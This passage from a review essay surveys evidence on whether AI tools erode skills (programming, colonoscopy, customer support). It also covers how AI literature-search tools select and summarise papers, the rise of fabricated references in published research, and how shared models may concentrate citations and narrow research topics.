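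Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to see how people used the assistant, and sorted most of them into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
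| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Programmers who had the assistant write all their code saved a few minutes and learned little. Those who kept asking it to fix their code took the longest and scored lowest, so time spent on a task is a poor measure of practice. The groups are tiny, though, and the top score of 86% comes from a group of two people. The programmers also chose how to use the assistant, and stronger programmers may be more likely to ask about concepts.

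The study covers about an hour of work, and no one knows whether the gap would have lasted. Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience. Shen and Tamkin did not test whether AI agents reduce learning further, but they expect so, because people using agents don't even have to work out what to ask at each step.

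Competitive programming provides some longer-term evidence. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. No one supervises the contestants or enforces a ban on AI, so users' good results may be partly due to AI. Yao therefore checked which users went on to two competitions that supervise entrants in person and prohibit AI.

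The patterns fit the idea that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it instead of practising. The data are observational, so they can't establish that AI held anyone back. But if Yao is right, two people who produce equally good work with AI can differ greatly in skill, and only a test without it will reveal the difference.

### Experienced doctors after three months with AI

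Students and programmers in these experiments were practising or learning something new. Experts who have already mastered a task might be less at risk of losing skill, and the best-known study of deskilling tested this.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. A higher rate tends to go with better cancer prevention.

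Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. The system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors continued to do some examinations without it. All 19 doctors had completed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

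The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the centres introduced the AI with those from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI was introduced, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth, and it fell at all four centres. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

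The rate was 25.3% on days when the AI was on and 22.4% on days when it was off, but the doctors had achieved 28.4% before they had the AI at all. Someone who compared only the first two rates would conclude that the AI had helped. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI in this way, if using it had already made doctors worse at the unaided examinations used for comparison. In this study, however, the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance.

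### What else could explain the fall

Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on AI in health care, told Scientific American that the findings suggest even highly skilled professionals might get worse at their jobs as they depend more on AI. The study's evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers, because the researchers did not control who received the AI or what else changed when it arrived.

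In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres began using AI. Busier or more tired doctors might have missed more growths. But Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Some of the extra colonoscopies may have replaced screening work that the study didn't count, so the doctors' total workload may have risen less than the number of colonoscopies did.

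The suspension could also have changed which patients came. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 compared with 62, which would tend to lower detection, and more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. The researchers adjusted for both differences, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred.

Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop, 12.1 points. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the growths most likely to become dangerous, per examination in both periods. There is therefore no sign that they missed more of these growths, but the study was too small to rule it out.

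Osmani also questioned whether doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's marks might search less thoroughly without them, while still being able to search as well as before. The study didn't record how long doctors spent looking, so it can't distinguish a lost skill from a changed habit, though the result for a patient examined without AI would be the same either way.

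In a letter to the journal under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue for a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and focus more on other parts. Doctors might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. Their argument is plausible, but the study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as a source of hypotheses and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

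### Whether the skill comes back

In one such trial, reported in June 2026 in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm.

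| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was taken away, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain, from 31.9% to 36.3%, largely disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. The three who had found polyps least often at the start did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase, which raised the group's average. A loss as large as the one in Poland would probably have shown up, because it lies outside the trial's confidence intervals for both groups, although the two studies measured detection differently.

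The results don't necessarily conflict. When researchers assessed the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the deskilling effect may therefore be temporary. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the AI much, since it didn't improve their detection.

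The Norwegian trial had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout, so ordinary improvement over time could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues describe another study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection held up over three years after AI came into use, but that result may also combine the effects of AI with those of experience.

Direct evidence of deskilling in medicine is therefore narrow. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of clinical reasoning published in October 2026, found such evidence in only one study, the Polish one.

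### Workers who kept what they had learned

People can also learn from an AI and retain what they learned. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI that suggested replies during live chats. Agents resolved about 15% more issues per hour on average, and the less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most. When the software went down, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than before they had it. Those who had followed its suggestions more closely showed larger gains during these outages.

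The way the tool worked may explain the contrast with the chatbot in the school experiment. Agents still talked with customers, chose whether to use or change each suggestion, and saw how the customer responded, so they kept getting practice and feedback. They also saw examples from an AI that had learned partly from the company's best agents. But the outages mainly show how fast agents worked, not whether they had become better at judging unusual cases or noticing bad suggestions.

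A similar hint comes from medical training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors trained with AI to doctors trained conventionally. The AI-trained doctors scored better on quality measures when they later worked independently, which counts against the idea that learning with AI always leads to never-skilling. However, the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could account for the result.

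### Evidence on analysis, searching and trading

Data analysis has the most direct evidence of the three. The consulting firm BCG ran an experiment in which consultants without technical training attempted data-science tasks, some using ChatGPT. BCG reports that 480 consultants and 44 data scientists completed it. Consultants who used ChatGPT could do work they had not known how to do before.

In an experiment described in Fortune (2024), consultants who had used AI did no better or worse than their colleagues on a later knowledge test taken without it. The article compares the AI to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while they have it on. The result is evidence that the consultants didn't learn from the AI, but not that using it left them knowing less than they otherwise would have. The experiment also provides little evidence about professional analysts, who have existing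 skills to lose.

Much analysis ends in writing, and Shen and Tamkin describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues that included writing tasks. People did better at tasks such as writing a performance review when they had generative AI, but the improvement did not carry over to later tasks they did alone. Here too, people failed to gain a skill. No comparable study appears to have followed experienced analysts for months and then tested them without AI.

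No study seems to have directly tested whether people's unaided skill at literature searching or trading declines when they rely on AI. Some experiments examine how much people learn about a topic from AI summaries, but that is different from how well they can search. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling. Its keyword search would have missed papers that used other terms, and most of the studies described here come from medicine, education and economics. Still, the result suggests that AI researchers have paid deskilling little attention.

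Conclusions about searchers and traders therefore rest on evidence from medicine, schools and programming, some of which may apply better than the rest. A scientist looking for papers, like a doctor looking for adenomas, can miss something and often never be told, so scientists might not notice if AI led them to search less thoroughly on their own. A single session with fraction problems is much weaker evidence of how a scientist's searching would change over several years.

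Trading is harder to compare with these tasks. Traders see their gains and losses constantly, but over a few months these may owe more to luck than to skill. A trader whose judgement had declined could still make money in a rising market, which could hide the decline from both the trader and researchers. To detect it, researchers would probably have to test traders' reasoning directly, for example by removing the AI and asking them to find planted errors in a set of company accounts.

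## How AI literature search decides what a researcher reads

A scientist who searches a database of papers relies on a tool but still makes most of the decisions, such as where to search, which words to use and which results to read. An AI search tool can make all of these decisions within minutes and return a finished answer.

In a documented search, the scientist also writes the decisions down. For example, a biologist who wants to know whether a drug slows a disease lists the drug's names, combines them with terms for the disease and searches two databases, noting the date and the number of results. She then reads every title and abstract and excludes papers by rules she set in advance, such as no animal studies. Another biologist can repeat the search and may notice that the first one forgot the drug's older name.

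### One question, step by step

Suppose the biologist types her question into an AI search tool instead. The tool first turns it into one or more searches. She used to choose the search terms, but now a language model has to interpret "slows", which could mean that patients live longer, lose their abilities more gradually or have less of some marker in their blood. The model may help her by adding terms she wouldn't have thought of. Some tools show the searches they ran, while others show only the answer.

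The tool then runs the searches on one or more indexes, which are stored catalogues of papers or web pages. Researchers used to choose the database themselves and could look up which journals it covered. With an AI tool, that choice depends largely on the supplier and on which websites allow the tool access. Researchers often can't see which journals are missing, or whether the tool searched whole papers or only their abstracts.

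The tool then ranks the texts. Many tools compare the meaning of the question with that of each text, and some also favour recent or much-cited papers. Databases rank their results too, but in a documented search the researcher would read the whole list, so the order would matter little. In an AI search, a paper that ranks too low is left out of the answer, and she rarely sees why.

An AI literature search tool passes only some of its results to the language model that writes the answer, and this selection replaces the researcher's own rules for including and excluding papers. The cut-off can be very low. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Schott, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested an academic search engine in which the model summarised only the top five results.

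The model's summary determines which findings the researcher hears about and how strongly they seem to agree, which she used to work out by reading the papers. She can't tell what is missing from the summary unless she checks the search results themselves. Schott and colleagues checked ten summaries by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, against the titles, abstracts and keywords it had received. Five were correct, four partly correct and one incorrect. The errors included details that were not in the sources, guesses about how a study related to the query, and missing results. Newer models may well do better.

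Finally, the tool attaches citations. This is the easiest step to check, because she can open a paper and see whether it supports the sentence. Cited papers don't always do so. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which about 30% of the statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support from its sources.

### How the choice of papers changes the conclusion

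*Writing literature reviews with AI* (Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues, 2026) used 280 papers that researchers had collected on how food systems change. A language model wrote one review from the papers it had selected and another from the papers the researchers had selected. The instructions were the same, but the two selections overlapped by only 20%.

The first review was mainstream, technocratic and politically neutral. The second was critical, paid attention to who holds power, and drew on more work from outside the dominant Western research community. The researchers hadn't asked for either approach. The comparison can't show which review was better, because the researchers' selection reflected their own judgement and another team might have chosen differently. But someone who read only one review would not have known that the same collection could support the other.

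Lahlou and colleagues call one of the problems the "bias of ignorance", because users don't know what the search left out. They found that better instructions could correct most of the other problems, but only when the user knew the field well enough to notice them. People gain that knowledge largely by reading the literature, which is the work they hoped to avoid by using AI.

### A test with 102 known papers

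Researchers usually can't count the papers a search has missed, because nobody has the full list. Al Kalbani and colleagues got around this by using a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. The review was based on a search for that exact phrase in Google Scholar, Web of Science and the journals of two meteorological societies. The search found 102 peer-reviewed articles, of which 18 discussed the plume in substance and 84 mentioned it in passing.

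In July and August 2026, the researchers asked five AI tools to find articles containing the phrase. Three were online assistants in research modes, which do many web searches before writing a report. The other two, Codex and Claude Code, were coding agents, which run on the user's computer and can operate its browser. The researchers tested each coding agent with and without a university library login.

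| Tool | Articles found (of 102) | Found with library login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 | not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 | not tested |
| Claude Code | 15 | 79 |
| Claude (web version) | 7 | not tested |

In the main comparison, the five tools together found 57 of the articles. Gemini's output put the number of articles that passed its screening at 35 but listed only 16 of them, so nobody could check the other 19.

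Many of the missing articles only mentioned the plume and would have added little. But no tool found more than 12 of the 18 articles that discussed it in substance, and one found only four.

The library login made such a difference that the coding agents seem to have been limited more by access than by their ability to recognise a relevant paper. The login gave them the university's subscriptions and also got them past websites that had blocked automated visitors, and the test can't separate the two effects. Blocking alone can hide even free articles. The American Meteorological Society makes its journal articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's requests, and the agent found none of the society's 11 articles before login. Codex, which the website did not block, found eight.

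The tools were also limited in what they could search. Web of Science covers only titles, abstracts and keywords, and returned 11 results for the phrase. Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned 183, but it restricts automated use and interrupted both coding agents. The journal *Weather* published 35 of the 102 articles, and its publisher provides the text of the oldest ones only as scanned images. The tools found only two of the 11 published there before 2005.

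These barriers may explain much of the tools' apparent bias towards recent work. The five tools found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. After login, Codex found 72% of the articles from before 2000 and 74% of those from 2020 onwards. But Claude Code still found only 39% of the older articles, compared with 93% of the newer ones. A researcher who sees few results from the 1990s can't easily tell whether scientists wrote little about the topic then or the tool couldn't reach what they wrote.

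### When the tools had every paper

Al Kalbani and colleagues then gave all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM, which answers only from documents the user uploads. They asked each tool to build a database of the articles, with a supporting quotation for each article. Every quotation from Codex and Claude Code matched the article word for word, while NotebookLM altered seven of its 101.

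The tools were worse at judging how much an article had to do with the plume. All three correctly identified the 18 substantial articles, but a tool that labelled every article "substantial" would have done the same. Codex came close to that, giving 84 of the 102 articles that label. Claude Code misclassified 40% of the passing mentions as substantial, and the other two nearly 80%.

The tools also wrote syntheses of the literature, and two experts rated them without knowing which tool had written each one. Both found them largely accurate. The expert who had not worked on the original review found little insight in any of them, while the review's lead author rated Claude Code's highly.

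All three syntheses were more confident about where scientists agree than the articles justified. One described "absolute consensus", despite instructions not to claim consensus that the sources didn't demonstrate. One also called the plume a warm, moist layer, but the original definition describes warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several of the articles make the same mistake, so someone who checked the citation could have found apparent support for it.

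None of the five searches or the syntheses contained an invented article. Codex and Claude Code had not been given the published review, but they proposed ideas for future research close to those in it.

The test covers one narrow topic. The researchers ran each tool once per task, so some differences between tools may be due to chance. Searching for an exact phrase is also unlike asking whether a drug works. Because the 102 articles are the ones people had found, the tools could not get credit for finding a relevant article that people had missed.

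### References to papers that don't exist

When a language model writes a reference without looking anything up, it does what it does with other text and adds words that plausibly come next. It may combine a real scientist's name, a typical title and a real journal into a reference to a paper that does not exist. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, give an example from a published paper on computing education, which cites "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", supposedly on page 36 of a 2020 conference volume. No article in that volume starts on page 36, and Denny and colleagues could not find any paper with that title.

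Tools that search before they write can cite the papers they find instead of inventing references, which may be why the Spanish plume searches contained no invented ones. Even so, invented references have become more common in published work. An audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, *Fabricated citations*, 2026). According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

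A second audit produced a much larger number. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, and three collections of preprints, which are papers that scientists share before peer review. They counted the references whose titles they couldn't match to any known work. Some references have always failed such a check, because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they subtracted the rate from before language models came into wide use:

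invented references ≈ (unmatched rate now − earlier unmatched rate) × number of references

By August 2025, the excess ranged from 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, a biology collection, to 1.91% in SSRN, which covers social science and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references across the four collections in 2025, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year.

The wider coverage explains only part of the gap between the audits. For PubMed Central alone, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in August 2025, about twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found there in more than three years. A comparison by Badalova and Mayr (2026) in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* helps to explain why. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a digital identifier, about 97 million out of 126 million, and an invented reference may be less likely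 to have one. They also counted individual references they judged to be fabricated. According to *Practical Neurology*, they estimated how often those judgements were right, but not how many fabricated references they missed.

The 4,046 is therefore closer to a minimum. The 146,932 is a statistical estimate, and it would include any other kind of unmatched reference that had become more common since 2022. Zhao and colleagues consider it conservative because their method accepts any reference with a real title, even if other details are wrong. They also found higher rates in papers whose wording suggested more AI use, which supports their view that language models caused much of the rise.

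Peer review doesn't reliably catch these references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and were later published, and estimate that about 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Most affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked papers from three leading conferences on language technology, where reviewers might be expected to know the problem well. The number of papers with at least one invented reference rose from 20 in 2024 (about 0.3%) to 275 in 2025 (about 2.6%).

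Automatic reference checkers help but raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. The checker that caught the most found 32 of the 33, but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references.

### What an invented reference proves

An invented reference proves that the authors did not read that source, but not that they skipped the others or that AI wrote the paper. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors may copy a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager. An AI tool asked to tidy a reference list could also garble the details of a paper the author knows well. Topaz and colleagues list other possible causes, including deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which sell fake research papers.

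Ordinary mistakes can look similar. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors didn't seem to match the publisher's records. Of these, 229 were correct in the paper itself and wrong only in the publisher's data. Another 225 had errors in the list of authors, most often a missing name.

A real reference doesn't prove that anyone read the source either. Scientists could always cite papers they hadn't opened, and an AI tool makes this easier by supplying a genuine paper with a summary. Zhao and colleagues believe that real papers cited for claims they don't make are more common than invented papers, and harder to detect. They also found that when a paper contained unmatched references, its real references favoured prominent authors more than the references in similar papers did. AI may have suggested many of these real references too, but this group also had more inexperienced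 authors, who might cite famous names anyway.

Real papers that go unread are probably a larger problem for a reader's agency than invented ones. A reader who looks for an invented paper will soon discover that it doesn't exist, but they have to read a real paper to discover that it doesn't support a claim.

### Learning from summaries and from searching

Researchers have also tested how much people learn when they read a summary instead of searching for themselves. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, argue that searchers gain deeper knowledge because they have to find and combine sources. People who read a summary skip this work, so they may end up with shallower knowledge even if the summary contains the same facts.

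Researchers ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants, online and in a laboratory. Participants learned about a topic from a language model or an ordinary web search, and in the main task they then wrote advice for a friend. Those who had used the language model reported shallower knowledge. In one experiment, described in PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, both groups used Google, but one saw its usual links and the other saw its AI summary. Differences between ChatGPT and Google as products are therefore less likely to explain the result.

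infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus journal article AI produces shallower knowledge than web search* (2025) reports that 1,501 evaluators rated advice as less helpful, informative and trustworthy when its writers had learned about the topic from language models rather than web search. The evaluators, who didn't know which source the writers had used, were also less willing to follow that advice.

Melumad writes in ScienceAlert that in another experiment, the language model included live web links in its answers, but people weren't motivated to open them once they had a summary. Their knowledge was still shallower than that of people who had used ordinary search. So a citation that a biologist could check in a minute may make little difference to what she learns.

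The experiments are good evidence that summaries can reduce learning, but weaker evidence of how much they reduce it. In samples this large, even a small difference can be statistically significant. As PsyPost notes, participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, so they had little reason to read beyond the summary. A scientist whose next experiment depends on the answer has more reason to read further.

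A smaller study, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's *Search or Chat?* (2026), found no such effect. It randomly assigned 194 people to research a debated topic, such as whether schools should require uniforms, with either a chatbot or a search engine. Participants listed arguments for and against before and after the research, and explained their own position. Chatbot users averaged 2.77 new arguments and search users 2.58. For critical reasoning, chatbot users' explanations scored 2.82 out of 4 and search users' scored 2.85. Neither difference was statistically significant.

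The two sets of results may be compatible. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen designed their study to detect a moderate effect, so it could easily have missed a small one. Their topics were also familiar, which left less to learn. The chatbot users also spent longer on the task, about eight minutes compared with five and a half. If summaries reduce learning mainly because people put in less effort, the effect might disappear when people keep asking the chatbot questions.

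*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) studied real web browsing and found that language model use was associated with greater exploration by individuals. This counts against the idea that AI users stop at the first answer. But curious people may be more likely to use AI, and general browsing may be a poor guide to how scientists read.

The study by Schott and colleagues comes closest to scientific work. Thirty social scientists and social science students searched for papers and data for up to ten minutes with AI summaries above the results and up to ten minutes without. With the summaries, they opened an average of 3.8 results instead of 4.7 and changed their query 4.3 times instead of 4.7. They also reported slightly less work and more confidence in choosing what to read. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they could be due to chance.

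Half of the participants preferred the version with summaries, often because it was faster or gave them a starting point. Eight preferred the version without, and seven had no preference. One of the eight said, "I wouldn't be sure to trust the AI overview without checking it myself". The summaries sat above an ordinary list of results, so anyone who distrusted them could ignore them and search as before. The study therefore can't show what researchers would read if the summary replaced the list.

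## How shared search and research tools change what science studies

Suppose 100 biologists want to know whether a drug slows a disease. There are 100 relevant papers, and each biologist has time to read ten. If they choose at random, every paper will almost certainly have at least one reader, because the chance that all 100 biologists skip a particular paper is about 1 in 38,000. If they all use a search tool that returns the same ten papers, nobody reads the other 90. Each biologist has still read ten relevant papers and has no reason to object to any of them. But if one of the other 90 reports a dangerous side effect, all 100 biologists miss it.

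Scientists tend to cite papers that are already famous, which sociologists call the Matthew effect, so their choices overlap even without AI. AI tools narrow a field only if they make those choices more alike than they would otherwise have been. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) traces this worry to earlier work on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many people rely on the same model and their decisions become correlated.

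A narrow focus can also be useful. When a new virus appears, thousands of scientists may drop other work to study it. Because they chose that focus, they can change it later. A field loses collective control when its members drift toward the same papers or topics without noticing what they are leaving out.

### Eleven models choosing from the same papers

In an ordinary search, papers differ in fame and in whether the tool can reach them, so it is hard to tell why a tool left one out. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed these differences to study how the tool chooses. The researchers collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small AI model to imitate a larger one. They kept each paper's title and abstract but invented new authors, reassigned the publication years at random, and hid where the paper had appeared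 and how often it had been cited.

They then had each of eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write 120 short texts, half literature reviews and half position pieces. For each text, the model saw a random panel of 30 papers and could cite at most ten. The researchers discarded the few invented references. As a baseline, they simulated picking the same number of papers at random from the same panels.

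Each paper appeared in about 30 panels, so random choice would give it about ten citations. By luck, the most-cited tenth (12 papers) would collect 15.6% of all citations. Each model's 12 most-cited papers collected between 23.3% and 30.2%. At the upper end, they averaged about 30 citations each, so that model cited those papers nearly every time they appeared. Each model also left between two and 20 papers uncited, while random choice left almost none.

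The models largely favoured the same papers. Alemohammad and colleagues calculated how much more or less often than chance each model cited each paper. A single shared preference explained 68% to 73% of the variation across the models. Models from different companies agreed almost as closely as models from the same company.

A biologist who distrusts one tool might gain little by adding a second from another company. The researchers measured how many papers two reference lists had in common beyond what chance would produce. Mixing all eleven models equally reduced this excess by only 28%, because mixing averages out only the preferences that the models don't share. The best mixture they found combined the three least concentrated models and still kept 55% of the average model's excess, while the best single model kept 60%. Most of the benefit came from avoiding the models with the strongest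 preferences rather than from combining different models.

The preference seems to depend on what the abstracts describe. GPT-5 mini favoured almost the same papers when it repeated the task with reworded titles and abstracts. When the researchers attached each title and abstract to a different invented author and year, the preference followed the text. The models tended to favour core methods and theory over applied work, such as a paper on detecting objects in 3D. They may have learned from their training data which kinds of paper scientists cite, or they may have arrived at similar judgements of what a citable paper looks like. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

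Favouring some papers can be reasonable. A short review of knowledge distillation, for example, probably should cite more work on core methods than on 3D objects. Alemohammad and colleagues also asked eight experts to choose from 53 of the same panels, to find out whether any competent reader would make the same choices.

| Who chose from the 53 panels | Citations going to the top tenth of papers | Papers never cited |
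|---|---|---|
| Eleven models | 24.5–31.9% | 8–26 |
| Eight experts | 18.9% | 2 |
| Random choice | 18.7% | 1.6 on average |

The experts' choices were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. The experts only had to select papers, while the models also had to write, so the researchers reran the models without the writing task and found that the models' choices were still concentrated.

However, one person completed 41 of the 53 panels, so the comparison is weak evidence about experts in general. The result is also hard to interpret, because someone who clicked on ten papers without reading them would produce it too. An expert with firm views about which papers matter should pick some of them repeatedly, but the choices showed no detectable consistency. Alemohammad and colleagues report the same pattern without the main participant, but that leaves only 12 panels. The experiment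 is good evidence that the models share a preference, but much weaker evidence that experts don't. In practice, human readers can also see who wrote a paper and how often others have cited it, so their citations may be just as concentrated as the models'.

The size of the effect depends on the limit of ten cited papers. In trial runs without that limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable preference. Some limit is realistic, since papers have limited space and an AI search tool may summarise only its top few results. The experiment covers only one topic, and because it stops at the draft, it can't show which suggestions an author would keep.

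The researchers also simulated a literature that fills up with AI-written papers. They used eight of the models and added the 120 texts from each round to the pool for the next. After 11 additions, the real papers made up about 8% of the pool and received about 16% of the citations. Each model still favoured some AI-written papers over others, but the models agreed much less about which ones than they did about papers written by people.

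### Narrower topics in research that uses AI

An experiment with 120 papers can't show whether real fields are narrowing. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of narrowing in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, papers whose authors had used AI in the research. It identified 310,957, or 0.75% of the total.

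Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it also became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Scientists who were already more productive may be more likely to take up AI. The advantage remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers, but they don't claim to have proved that AI caused it.

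To measure the breadth of topics, they used software that turns each title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions. Papers on similar subjects end up close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from the same discipline, found the centre of each group and measured its breadth:

breadth = distance from the centre of the group to its farthest paper

They repeated this 1,000 times per discipline. The AI papers covered 4.63% less ground, and the gap appeared in all six disciplines. This figure is a difference in distance, not a count of abandoned topics, although it is often read as 4.63% fewer topics. Because it depends on the single most distant paper in each group, Hao and colleagues also measured how evenly the papers were spread. AI papers were more tightly clustered on that measure too.

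One study used citations to measure how much scientists engage with each other's work. Suppose ten papers all cite the same original paper. Those ten form 45 pairs, and if one paper cites the other in nine of the pairs, engagement is 20%. Engagement was 22% lower on average when the original paper used AI. The later papers were more likely to build on the same popular work without citing one another, and some may have unknowingly repeated each other's research.

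Data availability seems to explain much of the clustering. AI methods that learn from examples need many of them, so scientists who want to use these methods have a reason to choose topics with plenty of data. Hao and colleagues found almost no link between the clustering and a topic's funding or earlier impact. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for which there is often little data, may be studied less.

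The comparison is between AI papers and other papers, so it doesn't measure how a field changed after AI arrived. If a few scientists move to data-rich topics and everyone else carries on as before, the field still covers as wide a range of topics. It narrows only if the rewards for using AI draw enough people away from other topics. The abstracts of AI papers may also look more alike than their subjects are, because many mention the same methods.

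Above all, the study covers every kind of AI since 1980, not just AI search. The most common methods include older statistical techniques for sorting data and neural networks for analysing images. An astronomer who used a neural network to classify galaxies in 2016 would count as an AI user, but a biologist who found all her papers through a chatbot in 2025 probably wouldn't, because her abstract wouldn't mention it. Such use is now common. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, and nearly half reported using some form of AI every day.

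In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) separated papers that use AI as a research method from those that only discuss it. Across 227 million works, they also found that research using AI was concentrated in relatively few topics. They assume that using a chatbot for literature search has a negligible effect on what science discovers, but the experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues is a reason to test that assumption.

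A group of papers can cluster on popular topics even when many of them are original. According to *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), papers that used AI were 16.1 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth for novel combinations of existing knowledge. But a thousand scientists could all study the same disease, each with a method nobody had applied to it before.

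### Whether language models have changed what fields study

Language models could narrow research topics more directly if scientists ask them what to study. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it to propose what to investigate when they were exploring research directions. But when developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

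People who take ideas from the same model may end up with similar ones. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes a review by de Rooij and Biskjaer that combined 19 studies and found that AI made people's ideas slightly more alike. The effect was stronger in tasks with a restricted subject than in open-ended ones. Research questions often resemble the restricted tasks. But scientists discard most of their ideas, and these results can't show whether they keep the similar ones.

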